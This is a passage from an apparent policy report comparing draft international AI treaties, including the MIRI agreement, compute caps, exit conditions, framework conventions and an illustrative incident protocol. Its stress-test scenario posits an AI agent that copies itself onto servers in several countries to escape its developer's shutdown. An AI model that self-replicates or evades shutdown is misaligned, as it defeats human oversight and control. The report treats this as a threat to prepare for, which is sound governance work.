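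Article IX requires each government to set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. International verification could include interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models.

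### Inspections, force and countries outside the agreement

Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance through their own intelligence services and by giving them all the information the technical body collects. It also protects whistleblowers and requires parties to offer them asylum.

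If one party suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Countries that stay out of the agreement normally cannot buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to join, because members can keep running AI under supervision.

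Article XII goes much further. It allows a party to sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its facilities if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build ASI. Except in an emergency, the party must first try sanctions and similar measures. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. Parties agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

The team bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and most international lawyers would not extend it to a training run that might become dangerous later. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. The team acknowledges that a workable agreement could leave the use of force implicit, but argues that stating it makes deterrence clearer. In an emergency, other governments would probably ask to remove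 the article on the use of force first.

### Changing the agreement and leaving it

Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need to change. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the whole agreement by consensus, and the changes bind every party. Other governments can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

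The agreement has no end date. Article XV allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice, but by then it must have handed over or disabled its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. In practice, it would lose most of its AI industry. It would also remain a legitimate target under Article XII.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law". Its training thresholds, 16-chip limit and withdrawal terms match those in the November 2025 draft, but the balance of power is very different.

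| Subject | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | A new International Superintelligence Agency | A coalition with a technical body |
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, including on challenge inspections | By consensus |
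| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Research | Restricts all work on kinds of AI beyond machine learning | Restricts work that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification |
| Amendment | Any party can block it | The Executive Council decides |

The later version would be easier to start because only two governments have to agree, but every other country would be asked to accept rules that the United States and China can rewrite. It is also called an agreement instead of a treaty, and in many places it uses the present tense instead of "shall", so that a party "does not" develop ASI. Treaty lawyers usually use "shall" for binding duties, so a government that wanted to evade the text could exploit the inconsistent wording, although this would be easy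 to fix.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the paper in its conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The abstract is unchanged, and the paper still includes the admission about political will.

### Objections to the MIRI draft

Critics of the research ban point out that Article VIII mostly leaves the problem to a committee, which would have to decide what counts as progress towards ASI while companies pressed it to be lenient. They have suggested firmer tests, such as requiring researchers to declare a specific task in advance or banning any system that still works well when copied into an unrelated field. The drafters have acknowledged that they do not yet have good answers on the details.

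Scher and colleagues defend the ban by citing American atomic energy law, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it and leaves officials to decide what to release. They also argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so even an imperfect ban would slow the field. That may be true over several years, but in the first weeks after an emergency thousands of researchers would not know whether their work was legal, which is a good reason to adopt the training limits first.

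Some AI safety researchers oppose the ban for a different reason. They would rather have governments take control of AI development and let it continue slowly, because more capable models are useful as research assistants and as subjects for safety experiments. Scher and colleagues reply that AI capable of solving the hard safety problems may be too dangerous to rely on. Defenders of the draft add that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it. Changing the treaty's wording won't settle this disagreement, which is mainly about how much safety work people can get out of powerful AI before they lose control of it.

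Another critic thought the 16-chip limit was too strict and that governments could safely allow 64. He calculated that 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, which used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The drafters answered that he should have used their own ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times lower, and that newer training formats double the chips' speed. Their answer is stronger if one accepts the ceiling, though the ceiling is itself a guess.

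The political objections are harder to answer. Critics ask why a superpower would give up so much control, and what would hold the agreement together for decades. Some have run war games of similar agreements and report that the agreements often break down. The drafters reply that they are imagining a world in which leaders already fear ASI, so a country that refused to join would lose access to chips and perhaps face sabotage. They have little confidence in their withdrawal terms and expect governments to renegotiate them. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger ways to hold parties to the agreement, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. A government worried about signing the present draft would surely like those even less.

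### The missing exit

The MIRI draft contains no test for when the halt should end. Outside the treaty text, MIRI lists some possible conditions but leaves the details open: several years of success in AI alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully. Critics see the lack of a test as a serious gap, made worse by the research ban, which may slow the work needed to end the halt. Defenders reply that the Executive Council could raise the limits once developers made a credible case for safety, and that officials at the time would know far better than today's drafters what to require.

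In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty with a limit on training computation like MIRI's, and asks when they should relax it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined sets out a test for when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly regulate early withdrawal.

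Finke grades possible conditions on how well they track risk, how well parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well they have worked before. A fixed duration is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor indication of whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the whole period preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks risk best, but experts disagree on how to measure it. Finke gives the absence of AI incidents a medium grade for tracking risk and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause incidents on purpose.

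He recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, while MIRI requires twelve. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might start building a large data centre, and the fastest one so far took about four months to build. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

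The agreement is weakest in its fifth year, because if extending it requires every party's consent, a government that wants to resume the race can let it lapse by refusing. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could approve the move to the next phase. This would reduce the risk of deadlock, but much would depend on which countries were chosen. Even so, a halt with an expiry date would be much easier to propose to a reluctant government than an indefinite one.

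### The compute cap treaty of 2023

Two years before the MIRI draft, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil wrote a shorter Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It has thirteen articles and sets two computation thresholds. Developers of AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP must follow safety regulations that each country writes for itself. Countries must prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computation.

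This ban is broader than MIRI's in that it covers the deployment, possession and use of AI systems above the limit, as well as their development. That was a modest demand in 2023, when few such models existed. Today it would require governments to switch off most of the AI services that people and businesses rely on, unless negotiators raised the limit or exempted existing models.

The verification provisions are much less developed. Countries report their own large concentrations of chips, accept that independent evaluators will need access, and promise to negotiate the rules for this later. They also promise to negotiate an international agency that would enforce the treaty, study powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until then, the parties would review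 the upper threshold in Geneva at least once a year.

For emergencies, the treaty requires each country to develop and regularly test a plan for stopping a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and to take part in a hotline between national leaders. Governments could adopt these two duties without the rest of the treaty, and without agreeing on any threshold.

It also has the closing clauses a treaty needs. It is open to all states, requires ratification, names the UN Secretary-General to receive the ratification documents, and enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. A country can leave with six months' notice. The low threshold for entry into force copies what worked for accident warnings in 1986, but those are useful even if few countries give them. Limits on AI need wider participation, and two countries with no AI industry could bring this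 treaty into force without affecting anyone who builds the technology.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would let AI development continue unless a model proved too dangerous. Two of its three authors work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit.

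Its main actors are AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. These institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as needed. Developers of models above the threshold would have to let the institutes test them at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that its development paused. The paper's abstract gives the institutes the authority to pause development, but in the detailed recommendations they only assess the risk, and governments enforce the pause. A real treaty would have to specify who has this authority, because a government might hesitate to stop its own leading company.

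The other recommendations support this system. Accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. Customs data, satellite images and inspections would help reveal hidden data centres. According to the paper, the treaty would need both the United States and China, and should ideally also cover military models.

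Leaving the threshold to the institutes avoids an unresolved dispute among the proposals reviewed in the paper. Their figures range from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold) to 10²⁵ FLOP (from the campaign group PauseAI). The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

The treaty requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they may not be able to make that judgement. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Developers could provide other evidence, such as a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. Even then, two institutes might disagree about the same results, particularly if one was American and the other Chinese. The proposal does not specify who would resolve such a disagreement.

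### Could governments adopt any of them quickly?

| | MIRI draft | Compute cap treaty | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Exit conditions paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
| Legal form | Agreement with 15 articles | Treaty with 13 articles | Recommendations for a treaty | Recommendations for part of an agreement |
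| What starts the duties | Entry into force, with no condition specified | 60 days after the second ratification | A model passes the threshold; a finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause | Not specified |
| Threshold | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Set by safety institutes | Assumes a compute limit but gives no number |
| Verifier | The United States and China, with a technical body | Self-reporting at first, then an agency still to be negotiated | Safety institutes, private auditors and possibly international inspectors | Not covered |
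| Exit | No end date; 12 months' notice to withdraw | An agency may lift the ban; six months' notice to withdraw | Pauses depend on the risk; no terms for withdrawal | Five years, with a possible two-year extension; four months' notice to withdraw |
| Readiness | Private draft | Private draft | Below a private draft, as it has no treaty wording | Below a private draft, as it has no treaty wording |

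None of the drafts was written specifically for use after an emergency. Scher and colleagues come closest, since they argue that leaders will need measures ready to adopt quickly once they decide to act. But they do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. Their example of a possible route has six stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and early work on verification, and the agreement takes effect only in the fourth. Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may respond only to actual harm, and recommend collecting reports of AI incidents now to build support for a treaty.

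The MIRI text would save negotiators the most work on substance, but it is incomplete. It has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, even though its 120-day deadline for registering chips runs from entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a clause takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented. That would suit an agreement between two countries, but in a larger negotiation any participant could delay the treaty. The draft also refers in seven places to annexes that nobody has written, including those meant to define AI chips precisely and set out the methods for monitoring factories. Negotiators could borrow the closing clauses from Miotti and Wasil in an afternoon, but specialists would need much longer to write the annexes.

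Another problem is that even if both governments signed at once, they might wait four months for a full register of each other's chips. The commentary on Article V includes a faster alternative, in which countries declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days. The team worries that a staged schedule would give governments more opportunity to hide smaller clusters. That risk is probably worth taking after a real emergency, because the largest data centres are the easiest to find and the most useful for training dangerous models.

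## What can be fixed in advance and what must be left open

Anyone who drafts for an emergency that has not happened yet must choose which parts of the text to settle and which to leave blank. A draft that settles too little hands negotiators the arguments they would have had without it. One that settles too much may suit a different emergency from the one that arrives. Chatham House sets three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement:

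- It has a fixed core. By the first full draft, states agree on its scope, its main obligations, its technical and political vocabulary and the way they will carry it out. They also agree in general terms on how to deal with a party that breaks the rules.
- Governments can adapt the rest. They choose modules to suit the sector, the organisations and the kind of harm involved, and an amendment procedure lets them go on adapting the agreement later.
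- Existing bodies stand ready to enforce it, alone or alongside new ones.

These requirements conflict in places. States can easily agree to report incidents to "a competent international body" because the phrase doesn't name one. But until one is named, no organisation can train staff to receive the reports.

Few suitable bodies exist for AI. Chatham House favours the AI safety institutes, whose international network could host rapid-response teams of technical experts, starting with allied countries. It also suggests that the UN's technology office write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. Neither could force companies to hand over information, and companies hold most of the knowledge about how AI systems behave and fail.

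National governments would have to compel disclosure and enforce any restrictions. Chatham House recommends that they prepare emergency powers that activate automatically under set conditions and let officials demand data or impose temporary restrictions, subject to court oversight. Without such powers, a government could accept a treaty duty to report incidents and still be unable to find out what had happened.

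### Framework conventions and their protocols

Treaty drafters usually separate a fixed core from adjustable parts by using a framework convention with protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, ask whether this form would suit AI. Such a convention normally has three kinds of clause. Some state the aims of the whole system. Others place vague but binding duties on the parties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies. The rest create bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, to organise the negotiation of protocols.

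Villalobos and Maas fear that without a common convention, two rival treaties might emerge. The United States and its allies could write one on the safety of AI models, with few restrictions that would make them lose their advantage. China could lead the drafting of another that stressed sharing AI's benefits and imposed strict measures against its risks. A convention with loose duties on both safety and benefit-sharing might keep the two camps together. It would also let states postpone detailed rules until they understood the technology better. Large treaties are very hard to amend, so a rushed text could leave governments with poor rules for decades.

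The drawback is that governments may do only the vague minimum while they wait for protocols, and the wait can be long. Villalobos and Maas give the time between the entry into force of several conventions and of the agreements that followed them:

| Convention | Later agreement | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
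| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

Villalobos and Maas, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, note that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the deadlock remains when they negotiate the protocols. The ozone case is the exception, and it resembles what proponents of a prepared text hope for. While states were negotiating the Vienna Convention, several governments proposed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but could not get them accepted. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer two months after states adopted the convention, and states agreed to limits in 1987.

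They recommend a hybrid in which the convention itself would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree, and leave only the disputed subjects to protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention, for example, set precise rules for moving hazardous waste across borders but left liability for damage to a protocol, which states adopted ten years later. An AI convention could also list the protocols that parties must negotiate and set deadlines for them. To make membership attractive, it could make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits conditional on compliance.

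Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the parent convention. If a crisis came before the convention was in force, such a protocol could not take effect, even if its text was finished. Drafters can avoid this by writing the emergency protocol so that it also works as a separate treaty.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, would be a poor parent treaty for an emergency protocol. It has exceptions for national security and defence, and Villalobos and Maas point out that its duties mostly repeat existing law. States that did not help negotiate it can join only if all the parties agree.

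A global alternative comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a short convention with one objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI), a set of principles and a conference of the parties. It recommends leaving most other institutions to protocols so that states can sign the convention quickly. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects ranging from access to AI tools and the sharing of economic gains to military use and the concentration of power.

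The first proposed protocol deals with catastrophic risks to public safety and sorts AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk need no common rules. Those with manageable risk need a licence under shared standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model. Only an international joint laboratory may build systems with a higher but tolerable risk, so that developers do not neglect safety in order to compete. Nobody may build a system with unacceptable risk until safety methods improve.

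Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the design against two scenarios. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, national governments regulate almost everything, and the joint laboratory has little to do. If AI advances fast and nobody can reliably control it, the laboratory takes over many of the most advanced systems and refrains from training the most powerful ones. The four tiers stay the same in both scenarios, and only the number of systems in each tier changes.

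States can agree beforehand what happens to an AI system at each level of risk, and leave scientists to decide later which systems belong at each level. This is a good way to divide the work between drafters and crisis negotiators, but it shifts the dispute to how systems are rated. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers have decades of data from reactors, while methods for estimating the risk of an AI system are new. The paper recommends relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. In an emergency, a government whose leading company owned the system would probably contest that estimate at once.

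The proposal also does badly on the requirement to rely on existing bodies. The safety protocol needs a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, the laboratory and an adjudicator. Some could grow out of present organisations, but no existing international laboratory trains the most advanced models. The paper also describes its protocols without drafting their text, so officials would still have to write the treaty.

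### A worked example: an incident protocol

The protocol below is narrower, so it shows more precisely what must be left open. It is an illustration written for this report, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It follows the two nuclear accident conventions of 1986, but adds a trigger based on the IAEA's earlier guidelines and a right to ask questions taken from the 2005 health regulations. Square brackets mark what negotiators would fill in.

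| Article | Outline |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The protocol covers incidents in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control, or in which someone uses an AI system to cause or prepare serious harm, if the effects may reach another country. It applies to [kinds of AI system]. |
| 2. Trigger | A party must give notice when a developer or operator in its territory activates [emergency procedures listed in an annex], or when its government learns in another way of an incident that may cause [level of harm] abroad. |
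| 3. Notice | The party warns every state that the incident may affect, directly and through [coordinating body], within [number of hours]. |
| 4. Facts to send | The party reports the time, the system and its operator, what happened, the known or suspected cause, the likely spread and the measures taken, as far as it knows them. It need not send [protected information]. |
| 5. Questions | Any party may ask another about a suspected incident, and so may [coordinating body] on the basis of unofficial reports. The party must answer within [number of hours]. |
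| 6. Contact points | Each party names an office that answers day and night, and tests the line every [number of weeks]. |
| 7. Assistance | Any party may ask for help. The others answer promptly and keep a list of the experts and equipment they could send. No party has to help. |
| 8. Control and costs | The state that asks for help directs the work on its territory. [Who pays, and who is liable for damage.] |
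| 9. Containment | [Each party stops or restricts the AI systems in its territory that are part of the incident, for a limited number of days.] |
| 10. Final clauses | Any state may join. The protocol enters into force thirty days after [number of states] consent, and a state may apply it provisionally from the day it signs. |

All of Article 9 is in brackets because it has no counterpart in the 1986 conventions. States could add it if the emergency made them willing, or leave it out without damaging the rest of the text.

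Three emergencies test the draft. In the first, an AI agent has copied itself to rented servers in several countries, and its developer cannot shut it down. In the second, attackers have used AI to break into the control systems of two countries' power grids, and nobody knows who they are. In the third, a developer finds that a user abroad has received substantial help in making a virus spread more easily, but as far as anyone knows the virus is still in a laboratory.

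| Article | System out of control | Attack on power grids | Work on a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Fits | Fits once investigators find that the attackers used AI | Fits, because it covers preparation |
| 2. Trigger | Fits if the developer notices and has a procedure | Developer's alarm fails; the victims' knowledge works | Fits if the developer monitors its users; otherwise fails |
| 3. Notice | Fill in the body and warn all parties | Fails if a party's government is the attacker | Fill in who may know during a police investigation |
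| 4. Facts to send | Fill in how much of the model responders may see | Fill in how to protect intelligence sources | Fails as written, because the facts could help others copy the work |
| 5. Questions | Fits | Fits, although a guilty government can lie | Fits |
| 6. Contact points | Fill in a line the AI system cannot read or imitate | Fill in a line that works without mains power | Fits, with health authorities added |
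| 7. Assistance | Fits | Fits | Fill in biologists as well as AI experts |
| 8. Control and costs | Fails, because the copies are in several territories | Fits once states fill in the costs | Fits once states fill in the costs |
| 9. Containment | Fill in which systems and for how long | Fails if the attackers run their own copy | Cuts off AI help but does not stop the laboratory work |
| 10. Final clauses | Fits | Fits | Fits |

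If a developer's own emergency procedure triggers the duty, the duty works only when the developer can see what its system is doing. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that no company monitors. In the grid attack, the victims would probably know before anyone in the country where the developer is based. An AI text therefore needs both halves of Article 2. The second half, like the 1986 convention, leaves a government to judge the likely harm.

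Article 8 fails because an AI agent can run in several countries at once. A reactor is in one country, and the government there can sensibly direct the helpers. If an agent is on servers in five countries, no single government can fill that role, and a shutdown in one country might prompt the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Drafters could provide for a joint command, but that clause would need long negotiation because governments rarely let foreign officials give orders about computers on their soil. A prepared text might only require governments to coordinate the timing of shutdowns.

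Article 4 shows that a list of facts copied from a nuclear treaty can do harm. A report on how a reactor failed is useful to 100 governments, but a report on exactly how someone made a virus more dangerous should not go to all of them. For biological cases, the protocol would need a shorter list and fewer recipients. If anyone released the virus, the International Health Regulations would also apply. They already require governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, so the protocol should specify which rules take precedence.

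Accident treaties assume that the government where an emergency starts did not want it to happen. That assumption fails if a party to the treaty is responsible for the grid attack, and better wording will not fix this.

The right to ask questions and the final clauses change little across all three cases, and contact points need only technical additions, so drafters could settle these now. Of the blanks, the coordinating body is probably the most harmful to leave open, because choosing it decides who learns of an incident first. In 1986 the choice was obvious. If states cannot agree on a body for AI, the draft could name a temporary one that serves until they pick another. Defaults like this are better than empty brackets because the text still works if negotiators run out of time.

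### The incident line between the United States and China

Part of such a protocol is already under discussion. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an AI incident alert system that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced the alert line. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

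*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ by one word. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. A treaty would need to define the term, because a literal reader could argue that an accident with an ordinary model did not count.

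Bessent has partly described the proposal's scope. In an interview, he discussed AI agents and malicious actors who use AI to create cybersecurity threats, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 he described a direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. The alerts would concern each country's own models. He gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

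The incident line was still at that stage when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he presented this as a major achievement. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident line. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

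The line provides what Article 6 of the illustrative protocol does, plus a general promise to do what Article 3 requires. The governments have not published a trigger, a deadline, a list of facts or a right to ask questions, and the announcements contain no promise of help. Neither government would have to warn anyone else, so if an American AI system escaped onto servers in Brazil, the United States would notify China over the line but would not have to notify Brazil.

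Washington and Beijing announced the line within a week of the proposal, without a disaster prompting them. More than two months later, the public still does not know how it will work. Perhaps governments can agree quickly on a purpose but then struggle to agree on procedure, in which case prepared articles would help. But the line may have been acceptable because it was vague, and a draft with deadlines and questions might have made both sides hesitate. Officials could find out by taking a list of facts and a testing schedule to the next round of the dialogue, since neither touches on export controls or model weights.

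### Preparing a meeting instead of a text

If so much has to stay open, governments might do better to commit in advance to a negotiation than to draft a treaty text. One proposal would have the United States promise now to pause its most advanced AI development for a month when an "intelligence explosion" begins, and to host an international convention during the pause. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up technological progress about as dramatically as the industrial revolution did. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, investment and economic statistics. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

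The delegates would write several treaties at once. Besides limits on AI, these might cover new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of AI systems that might be conscious.

The attraction is that people would know much more by then. Political leaders who now doubt the danger would have seen it approach, and AI could help delegates compare options and find compromises. An announced starting point also gives politicians a specific event to respond to instead of a gradual change. A country much more than a month ahead of its rivals would keep its lead.

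If the leader is only a few months ahead, a month-long pause could use up much of its advantage, and rivals could use the time to steal its models. The panel might also declare too early or too late that the trigger point has been reached, and very fast progress could make the rules obsolete before delegates could meet. Supporters answer that states could agree to start the pause automatically, but they concede that the plan is better suited to a change that unfolds over months or a few years than to one that takes days.

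A month is also very little time for the convention. In 1986, experts working from staff drafts still needed almost four weeks to negotiate two modest treaties on nuclear accidents. The convention would have about as long for half a dozen larger subjects. Its supporters expect people to prepare for it, just as much of the work on a new constitution usually comes before the constitutional convention. The plan would therefore still need drafts written in advance, and it would give them a set date and place to be considered, which they now lack.

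The promise itself would also be hard to write, because it would have to define which AI development stops, name the panel and explain how countries would verify one another's pause. States would therefore have to settle verification, the hardest part, before the convention opened.

Some supporters of an AI treaty make a different argument for leaving the wording open. Critics often object that nobody can say what the treaty would contain, and these supporters reply that negotiators do not normally know that when they start. In trade talks, each side arrives with things it wants to protect and learns what the other will give up, and they work out the rules from there. On this view, governments need to start with a clear, shared goal, such as that nobody builds superintelligent AI until it is safe.

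The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, a complete scheme for putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal, and neither became law. States later dealt with the problem piece by piece, through the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the arms limits of the 1970s. By contrast, governments wanted a pandemic treaty after COVID-19 but did not agree on what it should achieve, and after years of talks they adopted a WHO agreement with few firm duties.

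It seems right that private drafts such as MIRI's will not determine what a final treaty contains. This is an argument against making exact wording a condition for talks, but not against drafting. Those who make it want negotiations to begin immediately, because waiting for a crisis would leave no time to explore the details.

The nuclear comparison also shows how long agreement can take. Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then five countries had the bomb. On AI, even the shared goal is in doubt. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the leaders disagree about whether to have common rules, drafting treaty articles in advance will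 not resolve that disagreement.

### What early drafting saves when AI can write the text

AI can now draft treaty language in minutes, which removes one of the traditional reasons for preparing it in advance. The Chernobyl timetable gives a rough measure of how much time this could save. The two conventions were adopted 153 days after the explosion, and 61 of those days passed between the IAEA Board's request for drafts and the experts' first meeting. Even with instant drafting, the process would have taken more than 92 days, because governments also used those 61 days to choose experts and give them instructions.

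Private drafts lose the most value now that AI can write treaty text quickly, because their main benefit was giving negotiators a text to start from. AI cannot find out as quickly what each government will refuse. For the Kigali Amendment, finding this out took seven years of repeated proposals. An AI system can predict objections, but a minister may not know how much a clause matters until an industry or an army has complained about it.

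Some preparation is physical or technical and takes time no matter who writes the text. Engineers have to build devices that can monitor chips and test whether they resist tampering. Officials have to check whether the other side answers the telephone in the middle of the night. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises for decision-makers, and AI could make these much less work for drafters too. Drafters could test a text against hundreds of imagined emergencies and mark the articles that fail, as the table above does for three.

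The ease of drafting also creates a new problem. If every delegation can arrive with a complete treaty, written by its own country's AI and favourable to its interests, delegates may spend the first days of a crisis deciding which text to discuss. In 1986 the experts had one set of drafts from a secretariat they all knew. A prepared AI treaty text would save the most time if governments had already accepted it as the starting point for talks, even with its hardest articles still in brackets.

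## Who drafts the text and with what legitimacy

Governments will accept a text as their starting point only if they find its drafters acceptable. Political scientists treat this as a question of legitimacy, which roughly means having a good claim to be obeyed. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy if the people it governs had a say in making it, and output legitimacy if it serves their interests. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably the rule-makers worked. She argued that a bad process can undermine both input and output legitimacy, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI agents.

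Governments have to judge a treaty text prepared for a future emergency mainly by who took part in writing it and how they went about it, because nobody can see how well the treaty works before the emergency happens.

### The possible drafters

| Drafter | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | Whose interests it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | The danger it campaigns about | Donors and supporters | People who would benefit from the AI it wants to stop |
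| Think tank | Policy options and how officials think | Funders and a board | Countries where it has few contacts |
| Academic lawyers | Treaty wording and precedent | Other scholars | The engineers and officials who would have to apply the text |
| Staff of an international organisation | Past negotiations and members' positions | Member states, especially those that pay most | People whose own governments ignore them |
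| AI safety institutes | How advanced models behave in tests | National ministers | Countries without an institute |
| Coalition of states | What its own members will accept | Its members' parliaments and voters | Every state outside it |
| AI companies | How the systems work and fail | Owners and investors | People the systems may harm, and smaller competitors |

MIRI has been unusually frank about its limits as a drafter. Its drafters admit that they know little international law. In the earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they state that they are "not policymakers" and that the international community should write the real treaty, with negotiation and expert review. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that many people, including members of both houses of the US Congress, had asked for specific proposals, and concedes that the draft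 may contain "some foolish mistakes".

This candour improves throughput legitimacy but not input legitimacy. The ten reviewers Scher and colleagues thank by name in the later version include MIRI's own president and chief executive. The earlier version gave every party a vote in a conference that would set overall policy and adopt the annexes. The team moved control to the United States and China because it thinks an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes. It expects other countries to join once they understand the risks, encouraged by security or access to AI infrastructure, or pressed by sanctions if necessary. Most of the world would therefore join after the two governments had settled the terms.

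Think tanks usually know the policy world better, but they have no more authority to speak for anyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want their framework convention to establish a legitimate process for making key decisions about humanity's future. That process would help with decisions taken under the convention, but the convention has to be written before the process exists.

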